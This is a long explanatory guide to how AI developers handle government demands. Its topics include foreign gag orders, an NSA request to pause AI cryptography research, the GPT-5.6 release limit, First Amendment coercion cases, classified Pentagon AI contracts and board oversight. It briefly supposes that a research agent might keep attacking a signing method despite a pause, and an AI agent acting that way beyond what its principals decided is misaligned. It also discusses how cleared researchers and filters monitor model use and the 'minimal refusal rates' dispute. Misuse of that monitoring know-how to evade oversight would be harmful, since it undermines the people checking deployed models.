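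### When one country forbids what another requires

Suppose Tern, the invented AI company from the earlier national security letter example, stores chats for a hospital in Hamburg. Only the hospital holds the encryption keys. Britain gives Tern a technical capability notice that requires it to be able to decrypt all its customers' stored chats, so Tern would have to start keeping copies of the keys. British law forbids Tern to tell the hospital about the notice.

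EU data protection law conflicts with the British ban. Tern may handle the hospital's data only on the hospital's instructions. If another law requires Tern to do more, it must tell the hospital first, unless that law forbids this on important grounds of public interest. The exception covers only the law of the EU or one of its members, so it has not covered British law since Britain left. Tern could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for obeying the ban.

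Tern should raise this during the consultation, because the Home Office's code says the minister must work with companies to avoid conflicts with foreign law. It can ask the minister to leave EU customers out of the notice or to let it tell the hospital. If the minister refuses both, Tern can ask for a review and leave the keys where they are in the meantime. As a last resort, it can withdraw the encrypted service, as Apple did, and tell the hospital that the service is ending but not why. The hospital can then move its data before anything changes, but it loses a service it relied on.

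If foreign law forbids a company to tell its customer about a government demand for data, the EU's standard contract for sending personal data abroad requires the company to make its best efforts to get the ban lifted and to document those efforts.

Israel reportedly required its cloud providers to signal when they had secretly given its data to a foreign country. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call described leaked Israeli finance ministry documents about Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021. Israel feared that a foreign court could obtain its data and forbid the companies to disclose this. By this account, the contract required a company that had handed over Israeli data under such a gag order to pay Israel within 24 hours. The amount was based on the foreign country's telephone code, with 1,000 shekels for the United States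 (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the order prevented the company from even indicating the country, it had to pay 100,000 shekels.

Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said it was wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal duties, and Israel's finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law. The documents are evidence of what Israel asked for, but there is no public evidence that either company ever sent such a payment.

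A judge would very likely treat a payment like this as disclosure, because its only purpose is to give the customer information that the gag order keeps secret. An AI developer selling to foreign governments should look for such terms before signing, including in the payment schedule, where a lawyer checking only the confidentiality clauses might miss them. The developer can safely promise to notify a customer of a demand whenever the law allows, and to ask a court or the issuing government for permission when it doesn't.

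## Handling informal requests to delay, limit or stop work

Officials sometimes ask an AI developer to hold back work without citing any law. One known case began in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Much of the internet's encryption depends on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. The companies had not broken this encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause the work, and the matter stayed secret for months.

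### What is known about the pause

The companies have confirmed part of this account. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement does not mention a request to pause. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long everyone involved kept quiet before the NSA publicly urged faster encryption upgrades on December 2.

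The evidence for the pause comes from unnamed sources. Two people told Reuters that all three companies had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October. Google reportedly almost stopped its work in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the New York Times described a request to halt the work and leave anything further to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. The three news organizations may have relied on some of the same people.

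On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It described its work with AI companies as protection against foreign spies and said American technology could be developed "at full speed with confidence" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). But DiMolfetta pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). An official could ask for a halt in one branch of mathematics and still sincerely believe that the agency wasn't slowing technology down.

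OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to an on-the-record confirmation. He said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. His remark suggests officials had made some decisions of this kind, but he didn't mention a pause.

There are good reasons to go slowly. No single company can repair a weakness in widely used mathematics. Every bank, browser maker and phone company has to move to new methods, which takes far longer than using a published attack. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, even though that is years earlier than they had planned.

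Critics of the pause doubt that it gains much time. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also noted that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

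Caution is a stronger reason to withhold results than to stop research. The risk of theft is also a reason to stop, since stopping would leave no new discovery to steal. But a company can reduce that risk by limiting the work to a few people on well-guarded machines, and continuing the research lets defenders learn which systems to replace first.

The US government has tried a milder arrangement before. In 1981 an American Council on Education study group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. Researchers could decline, and the whole field knew about the arrangement. It applied to publication and did not restrict the research itself.

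The 2026 request may be developing into a set of rules. Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown AI companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The rules would also limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Until an agency cites a legal power, a company that receives such a draft can treat it as a proposal and raise objections.

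### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI was far more open about an earlier request. On June 26, 2026, it told staff and the public that the government had asked it to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Officials reportedly approved the early customers one by one. The restriction lasted about two weeks. The White House denied that OpenAI needed its permission to release the model.

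That denial was probably legally correct, since no public order required a license for GPT-5.6. But Commerce had sent its letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier, after a voluntary request failed, and Fable 5 was still switched off. OpenAI's managers could reasonably wonder what would happen if they declined too.

OpenAI said it had limited access "at the government's request" but didn't identify the official, the agency or the reason. Even so, a customer who was refused access knew to complain to the government as well as to OpenAI, and a member of Congress knew there was a request to ask about. Nobody could complain or ask about the encryption request during the months when it was secret.

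Letting officials approve each customer is a much larger concession than waiting two weeks, because they can then decide which bank or software company gets a powerful tool before its competitors. A developer that agrees to this should ask for the criteria in advance and for a reason with each refusal. Rejected customers will want to know why, and the developer's sales staff will otherwise have to guess.

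### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

The President had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, but agencies had until August 1 to design its voluntary framework for reviewing models. So when OpenAI responded to the request, the government was not yet required to have a settled procedure for making it.

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer may ask whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early, besides giving the government up to 30 days with it. Those 30 days come before the partners get the model, so if the partners then have it to themselves for a month, everyone else could wait about two months.

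The NSA's director consults other officials and uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are covered. The order is unclear about who controls access to the results. It calls for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Senator Budd's office takes this to mean that the director controls the sharing. But "such a determination" could just as well refer only to whether a model is covered, and a developer that wants to see its own model's score can make that argument.

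The order's disclaimer of licensing covers only one section, stating that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies already had, including the export power that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue if officials kept its model for 40 days.

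The voluntary design carries risks for both sides. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government may miss dangerous models if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. Companies that join may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details from several developers in one place, making them an attractive target.

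The unpublished framework reportedly limits employee access. Such limits may be sensible, because the order calls for protection against insiders who might steal or leak a model, but they can also exclude employees who would notice that a review had gone wrong. Outsiders don't have a list of participants. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

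The best argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. A foreign government might also learn from a published threshold which hacking skills American officials consider most dangerous. And companies will share more about unreleased products if they trust the government to keep the information confidential.

Senator Budd's office argues that published findings help later researchers. That conflicts with keeping test results secret, but without revealing any test questions, officials could publish rules on who may ask for a delay, how long it can last and how a company can object. Without such rules, a developer can't easily tell whether an official who asks for three more weeks is following the framework or improvising.

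### When pressure becomes unlawful

American officials may urge a company to do something, argue with it and criticize it in public, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening it with punishment to suppress speech. The courts have worked out the difference mostly in cases where officials pressured one business to silence someone else.

| Case | What officials did | Who gave way | Who sued | Result |
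|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) | A Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of "objectionable" books and mentioned prosecution | The distributor | Publishers | The Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional |
| *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) | A sheriff pressed card companies to stop serving a classified advertising site | Visa and Mastercard | The site | An appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop |
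| *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) | A New York regulator allegedly offered leniency to insurers that dropped a gun rights group | Insurers | The group | The Supreme Court let the case proceed |
| *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) | Federal officials urged social media companies to remove posts | The companies, at least sometimes | Two states and five users | The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to sue |

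The commission in *Bantam Books* could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But it told the distributor that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions and had sent its lists to the police, and an officer usually visited afterward to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor sent the books back. The justices looked at how the system worked in practice and rejected the state's argument that this was only advice, concluding that people don't lightly ignore a veiled threat from a public official.

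The current test comes from *Vullo*. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials violate the First Amendment when someone could reasonably understand their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts commonly consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

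Those factors give a mixed answer for the 2026 requests. The NSA doesn't regulate AI developers, which makes its request look more like persuasion, but that isn't decisive, because the sheriff in *Backpage* had no authority over card companies either. Commerce does have such power and had just used it, and a judge could weigh that even if the official who called OpenAI never mentioned it. But having the power can't be enough on its own to make a request coercive, or no regulator could ask for anything. The exact wording of the requests matters a great deal, and the public doesn't have it in either case.

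A developer would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. A research paper is plainly speech, so a demand to withhold one fits these cases well. Running a model to search for a flaw in an encryption method, or selling access to a new model, is harder to describe as speech. A company could argue that research is a necessary step toward publishing, but no court appears to have settled how far that argument applies to AI.

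The business that gave way did not bring the lawsuit in any of the four cases. The distributor and the card companies had little to gain from fighting over someone else's speech, and a good deal to lose. The people who did sue knew they had been harmed and roughly who was responsible. In 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the government demanded it. Again, the lawsuit came from the app's developer and not from Apple.

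When a company complies quietly, there may be nobody in a position to sue. A university cryptographer who would have built on Anthropic's unpublished results doesn't know what they were. If the cryptographer did find out, *Murthy* would be a serious obstacle. The justices wanted evidence linking a particular official's pressure to a particular restriction, and the social media companies had often had their own reasons for removing posts. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise might well have kept their code-breaking methods private even if the government hadn't asked.

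A company that changed its mind and sued would have other problems. The statute normally used to challenge federal agencies generally covers only final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has no legal consequences. Courts almost never award damages against federal officials for violating the First Amendment. (When the Vullo case went back to the appeals court, the court held that even Vullo, a state official, was immune from damages.) That leaves a court order telling officials to stop, which is of little use once a two-week delay has ended. Officials can also withdraw the request as soon as a company sues.

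### How to answer a request

A court will probably never review the request, so the company has to do so itself. The lawyer should first check whether the company has signed a testing agreement or joined the framework, because a "request" under a signed agreement may be a contractual duty. If the company has done neither, the following steps cover most cases.

1. **Ask for the legal basis in writing.** One sentence is enough: "Please identify the law that requires this, or confirm that the request is voluntary." If the official won't answer, the lawyer can send a summary of the call and ask for corrections by a certain date. When the subject may be classified, a cleared lawyer should do this through a channel the agency approves, and not by ordinary email.
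2. **Ask what is classified.** "All of it" is not a usable answer. The lawyer needs separate answers about the existence of the request, the agency's name, its reasons and the company's own findings, and should ask for an unclassified version to show people without clearances.
3. **Record the request and the decision.** Besides the details of the call, the note should include any mention of licenses, contracts or investigations, name the executive who agreed, and say whether the company would have done the same thing unasked. Without that last entry, nobody can later tell what the pressure changed.
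4. **Set an end date.** The restriction should lapse unless the agency asks again in writing and the executive agrees again. The company can also tie the end to an event. After the NSA's public warning of December 2, for example, there was less reason to hide that officials were worried about AI and encryption.
5. **Decide who must know for compliance to be real.** A chief executive can't pause research by agreeing to it on the phone. The people who run the experiments have to stop.

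As a compromise, the company can offer to hold back a paper while continuing the research, or to move the work to a smaller team with tighter security. Software security researchers already delay publication too. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Replacing encryption takes much longer, but 90 days would be a reasonable time to wait before reviewing a pause.

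A company that accepts a small team coordinating with the NSA could easily overlook the risk that the team's research will be classified. Officials normally can't classify a company's privately funded research, but they might argue that a team taking direction from the agency works for the government. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it. Before the team starts work, the company should get a written answer about who will own and control the results.

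Developers that receive the same request should also decide separately. An agreement among competitors to stop a line of research can raise antitrust problems, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that tacit approval from officials gives companies no immunity. The Defense Production Act, however, has a formal procedure for voluntary agreements that offers an antitrust defense. There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed among themselves to pause.

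Officials may also point to promises the company has already made. When Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it was critical that developers act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the President in September 2026. A general promise to act responsibly does not oblige a company to accept every later request, so the lawyer should ask which commitment the official means.

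Suppose an NSA official phones Tern, the invented AI company from the earlier examples, and asks it to stop looking for weaknesses in a common method of signing documents digitally. Tern's record might read like this:

| Entry | What Tern writes down |
|---|---|
| Request | Phone call on April 5, 2027, with the official's name and words |
| Legal basis | None; the official confirmed by letter on April 7 that the request is voluntary |
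| Classified | The agency's detailed reasons, which a cleared lawyer read and this record omits; the request itself is not classified |
| What stops | New experiments on the signing method, and publication of results so far |
| What continues | Safety tests before each release, with the results limited to four people |
| Who decided | The chief executive, after advice from the general counsel and the head of safety |
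| Would Tern have done this anyway? | It would have delayed the paper, but not stopped the experiments |
| End date | May 5, unless the NSA asks again in writing and the chief executive agrees |
| Who must know | Nine researchers, two managers who allocate computing power, the engineer in charge of research agents, and the safety testers |

The engineer is on the list because AI agents now do some of the research. An agent instructed to work through open problems in number theory may attack the signing method without any human deciding to break the pause. Somebody has to change its instructions and search the results it has already saved. Tern would also have to tell any overseas office that does similar work, or the research might carry on there.

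Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release to learn what the models can do. If Tern's managers passed on the request as "stop all cryptography work", Tern's safety testers might drop that check, and Tern could sell the public a model without knowing whether it could forge a signature.

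## Classified contracts and the staff who cannot see how their models are used

AI developers usually take on classified work by choice. Once a company signs the contract, most of the people who built the model cannot find out how the customer uses it, and the few who can are not allowed to tell them.

### What the company and its staff sign

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can be considered for access only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for work that requires it. The government then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, which covers the company and not just a building. The company must exist under US law and have a record of lawful conduct. It also must not be under so much foreign ownership or influence that clearing it would go against the national interest,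 which may matter to developers that have raised large sums abroad.

The senior management official, who has authority over the cleared operation, needs a personal clearance. So do the facility security officer and the official who guards against insider threats, who may be the same person. The agency decides which other managers and directors need clearances, and the company can formally exclude the rest.

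Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". A company therefore can't lawfully leave its classified work to a few engineers without keeping that official informed. But the official may be the head of a subsidiary rather than the chief executive whom the public knows. The government clears parent companies and subsidiaries separately, and OpenAI's 2025 defense award went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC.

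The agency attaches a security specification to the contract, normally a standard form called the DD 254. It sets out the classification level of the material, where staff may handle it and who must approve any public release. It often refers to a longer guide that lists what is classified, topic by topic. The company's lawyer should read both before signing, because they cover questions that staff will ask later, such as whether the model's name or the number of military users is secret.

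Each cleared employee also signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. The agreement is with the US government, not the employer, so a chief executive can't release an engineer from it, and it still applies after the engineer leaves the company. It covers spoken and unmarked classified information as well as marked documents. An employee who isn't sure whether something is classified has to check with an authorized official before repeating it.

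Defense contracts can restrict the release of unclassified information. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires contracting officers to add a disclosure clause when the company will handle or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". The clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars the company from releasing any unclassified information about the contract or a related program. It exempts information that is already public, information from projects that officials have certified in writing as fundamental research, and releases that the contracting officer approves in writing. The company must request approval at least 10 business days before the release and specify the information, the medium and the purpose. A developer bound by this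 clause therefore could not respond to a news story the same day with new facts about the contract.

The clause applies only to releases "outside the Contractor's organization", so it doesn't stop a company from telling its own uncleared staff unclassified facts about the contract, though managers may reasonably worry about leaks. It may not apply to the main AI deals, because the 2025 awards were "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that Congress created partly for prototypes. The standard purchasing rules mostly don't cover these agreements, and their secrecy terms depend on what the two sides negotiated.

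### The contract, its terms and its use

When someone at a company says that a contract "is classified", they could mean that its existence, its terms or the customer's use of the model is secret. Often only the use is wholly secret.

Contractor security rules have long let a company announce that it has won a classified contract, and roughly what the contract is for, unless the subject is itself secret or the agency objects. Often the government makes the announcement itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as winners of contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon named the companies that would supply its classified networks (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon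 deals* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Work for intelligence agencies is less likely to be announced, as the leak about the NSA's use of Mythos Preview suggests. Smaller contracts can also escape notice. Poulson, who writes about technology companies' intelligence work, reported that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, and complained that the public can learn less and less about other transaction agreements. Staff may find a clue in their company's job listings, which may include roles that require a personal security clearance even if the company doesn't advertise its facility clearance.

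These contracts often mix classified and unclassified terms. OpenAI published several clauses of its agreement, so those clauses are presumably unclassified. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, citing The Information, reports that the full details of Google's contract are classified. An agency might classify the part that names a mission or a network and leave the rules on acceptable use unclassified. An employee told that "the contract is secret" can therefore reasonably ask which clauses are classified and whether the company has sought approval to share the rest.

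The customer's use of the model is normally classified, including the documents given to the model, the questions people ask it and its answers. Even a request to shorten a routine memo is stored on a classified network, and nobody may copy it out until an authorized person has reviewed it.

### What each company can observe

The public knows much more about OpenAI's 2026 agreement than about the others.

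| Company | What the customer may do | Who controls the safeguards | What the company can see of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI, by its own account | Enough to verify its limits, by its own account |
| Google | Reportedly any lawful government purpose | Google must reportedly adjust them when the government asks | Not public |
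| Anthropic, under its earlier contract | Reportedly no "all lawful use" clause | Unclear how much the contract settled | Not public |
| The other six companies | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the model. The model runs only on cloud servers, where OpenAI can run and update classifiers, programs that scan for forbidden uses. The company says it does not supply a version with its safeguards off and could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

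Critics objected that the published clauses still left room for surveillance of Americans. On March 2, 2026, OpenAI announced new wording that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for such surveillance, including with personal data the government buys. It also said the NSA and other defense intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. The next day, Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that "intentional" would let officials call any violation an accident. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told the same outlet that OpenAI could clear up the matter only by releasing the contract. He is right that extracts can mislead, because an unpublished clause can limit or override the ones the company chose to publish.

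Google signed its deal on April 27, while some of its researchers were protesting against it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Under the reported terms, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google does not have "any right to control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations. Tom's Hardware adds that Google must help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Most of this comes from The Information, and Reuters could not verify it, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. Google confirmed that it had amended its contract, and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson on uses such as logistics, translation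 and fleet maintenance.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That seems a fair description of the reported surveillance wording, since "should not" is weaker than "must not". The ban on a veto covers only lawful decisions, but Google can hardly dispute the government's judgment that a use is lawful if it never sees that use. Google's spokesperson said that the Pentagon gets access through an API, but a customer can run an API entirely inside its own network, so this doesn't settle what Google can see.

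### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of these companies to run a model on classified networks. According to TheZvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, its contract had no clause allowing "all lawful use", and the Defense Department asked for one later. TheZvi could not tell how many of Anthropic's protections came from the contract and how many from a good working relationship, which a new official can abandon overnight.

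Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in late February 2026 it publicly refused to drop these limits. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day, hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand.

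The government relied on two laws for the designation. The rules for one define the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must obtain a recommendation based on an intelligence assessment, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Department of War rules that took effect on February 1, 2026 also let the Secretary withhold the reasons for an exclusion. If the Secretary does so, the supplier can't challenge the exclusion in a bid protest or in federal court.

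Anthropic was able to challenge both designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

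The two judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is awkward for OpenAI, which loses its main way of enforcing the limits it negotiated if the government treats any continuing control as a threat. But commanders have good reason to worry that a company able to update its filters to block a forbidden use can also block a permitted one, perhaps by accident and in the middle of an operation. As a compromise, a developer could offer to test each filter update with the department before installing it and to keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

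### The records lawsuit

The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026 it published more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the four July 2025 contracts and later amendments (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Only OpenAI's papers included a document about classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

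All four contracts provide for the companies and the department to exchange information. They also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies help the department anticipate dangers from AI models that don't exist yet, according to an excerpt from The Intercept. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubted that the companies can forecast as well as the contracts claim. Some defense officials may still hear about a developer's next model before most of the developer's employees do.

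The most disputed document is an updated OpenAI contract labeled P00003. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it called for a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the department had agreed to remove it.

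There is evidence against that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. On February 6 both sides signed a separate paper indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the department needed more time. The February 6 paper may refer to a later text without the clause, so OpenAI's account could still be true. OpenAI could probably settle the question by publishing the relevant page of the final contract, with the department's permission.

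The department evidently wanted fewer refusals, whichever version the two sides signed. There are innocent reasons for this. An army medic who asks how a nerve agent affects breathing needs an answer, and a model trained for the public may decline to give one. But "minimal" sets no lower limit on refusals. Engineers told to reduce refusals need a list of requests that the model should still refuse, or they may treat every refusal as a fault. That list might be classified, and then the company's uncleared safety staff could not check it.

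### Whether cleared researchers can oversee the work

To address the problem of secrecy, OpenAI promised to keep safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". In its public description, OpenAI does not say how many there are, whether they read what users type or only give advice when asked, or whether they can stop anything.

The volume of prompts is one obstacle to reviewing how a model is used. Suppose the invented company Tern supplies a model that answers 100,000 prompts a day on a classified network, and a filter flags one in 500. If each of the 200 flagged prompts took five minutes to read, four cleared researchers would each spend about four hours a day on them. They could manage that, but they would read almost none of the other 99,800, so they would depend on the filter to catch the right ones.

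A researcher who reads a prompt may still not be able to tell whether the use is acceptable. An analyst might give the model a table of phone locations and ask which of the phones' owners meet regularly. This is ordinary intelligence work if the owners are foreign soldiers, but it is what OpenAI promised to prevent if they are American protesters. The researcher sees the table, but the file identifying the owners may belong to a program for which the researcher has no need-to-know.

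*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, cites a national security lawyer who was "very skeptical" that the department would keep OpenAI's people meaningfully involved in sensitive work. The lawyer is unnamed and had seen only the published extract, so this is not strong evidence. But the lawyer's doubt fits how need-to-know works, since officials show the most sensitive uses to the fewest people.

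Even a researcher who finds a clear violation can describe it to only a few people.

| Who at Tern or the agency hears about it | What the researcher may tell them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared colleague on the same contract | The details | Check the researcher's judgment |
| The senior management official | The details, unless a special program excludes this official | Complain to the agency, or prepare to end the contract |
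| The uncleared head of safety | Unclassified facts only, and perhaps not even that there is a problem | Ask the senior management official to look into it |
| The agency's contracting officer | The details, if cleared for that program | Pass the complaint to officials who can stop the use |

Six senators, including Mark Warner and Elissa Slotkin, wrote to OpenAI, Amazon, xAI and other companies on March 25, 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked whether each company had a procedure for cleared staff to alert uncleared leaders to possible misuse, and requested documents to prove it. They also asked when the company would tell congressional committees about unlawful or unethical use, and whether its contract limited such disclosure. They requested answers by April 3. A company should be able to answer both questions publicly, or at least in unclassified form, because procedures for handling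 complaints are rarely military secrets.

The answers would also show whether the company had thought about what the uncleared person does next, which is the harder part. If Tern's researcher tells the head of safety only that "our limits are holding", the head of safety can't tell whether the researcher checked every flagged prompt or only three. If the researcher says there is a problem but can't describe it, the head of safety can't tell whether it is a misconfigured filter or an illegal killing. Neither statement gives the head of safety enough information to justify a serious step such as ending the contract.

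A company can make such assurances more useful by agreeing on their form with the agency before work starts. Tern's researcher could answer the same few questions every month:

1. Did I have the access that the contract promises?
2. Did the filters run all month on the agreed settings?
3. Did someone with authority answer every concern I raised?

None of the answers describes a military operation. But if the answer to the first question were "no", the head of safety would know that the oversight Tern has promised the public isn't happening, and could act on that without a clearance. Tern could decide in advance that after two such months in a row, it will complain formally and supply no new model until the agency restores the access.

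The agency might refuse, because a sudden change in the answers could hint at a new operation. It would have a better case for withholding the number of flagged prompts, which could reveal how busy a unit is. Tern must not use a private code to get around a refusal, since a signal that conveys classified information is also a disclosure. But officials have some room to agree. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing publicly without going into anything sensitive, because he felt he owed it to people.

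A monthly statement of this kind would do less at Google, if the reports of its contract are accurate. Even if a cleared Google researcher saw every prompt and objected to one, the company would have no right to stop a use the government considers lawful. It could ask officials to reconsider, or decline to renew the contract. OpenAI says it has more control. Its uncleared staff could ask for evidence that doesn't require a clearance to read: how many researchers have access, whether the department has ever denied them access, and whether anyone outside the sales team can order a filter switched back on.

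## Informing the board and keeping a record it can check

Directors who never learn of a government demand can't supervise how the company's executives answer it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors may see and what their executives must report.

### What directors may see and officers must report

A director of a Delaware company may inspect its records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". Courts call this access "virtually unfettered", according to Manwaring's *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (2016).

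A director's right to company information has a few exceptions. A director allied with a controlling stockholder may not get the files of a committee that the board set up to negotiate with that stockholder. Giles's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors' Right to Access Corporation Information* covers a dispute of this kind. JD Supra's *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services Inc* describes an "almost unprecedented" decision to limit the access of a director who wanted the records to compete with the company or harm it. But Pileggi's *Chancery Rules on Rights of Director to Corporate Information* (2013) summarizes a case from that year in which a company could not use lawyer-client privilege to keep confidential material from a director. A general counsel who has written a memo about a government demand would therefore usually have to show it to a director who asked, unless federal secrecy law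 forbade it.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning of problems, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Delaware's Supreme Court applied this test to the ice cream maker Blue Bell in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after three customers died in a listeria outbreak. According to the stockholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee and no schedule for discussing food safety, and managers passed on favorable reports but withheld alarming ones. A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside monitoring. The Supreme Court let it proceed because food safety was so central to the business that the board itself had to try to oversee it.

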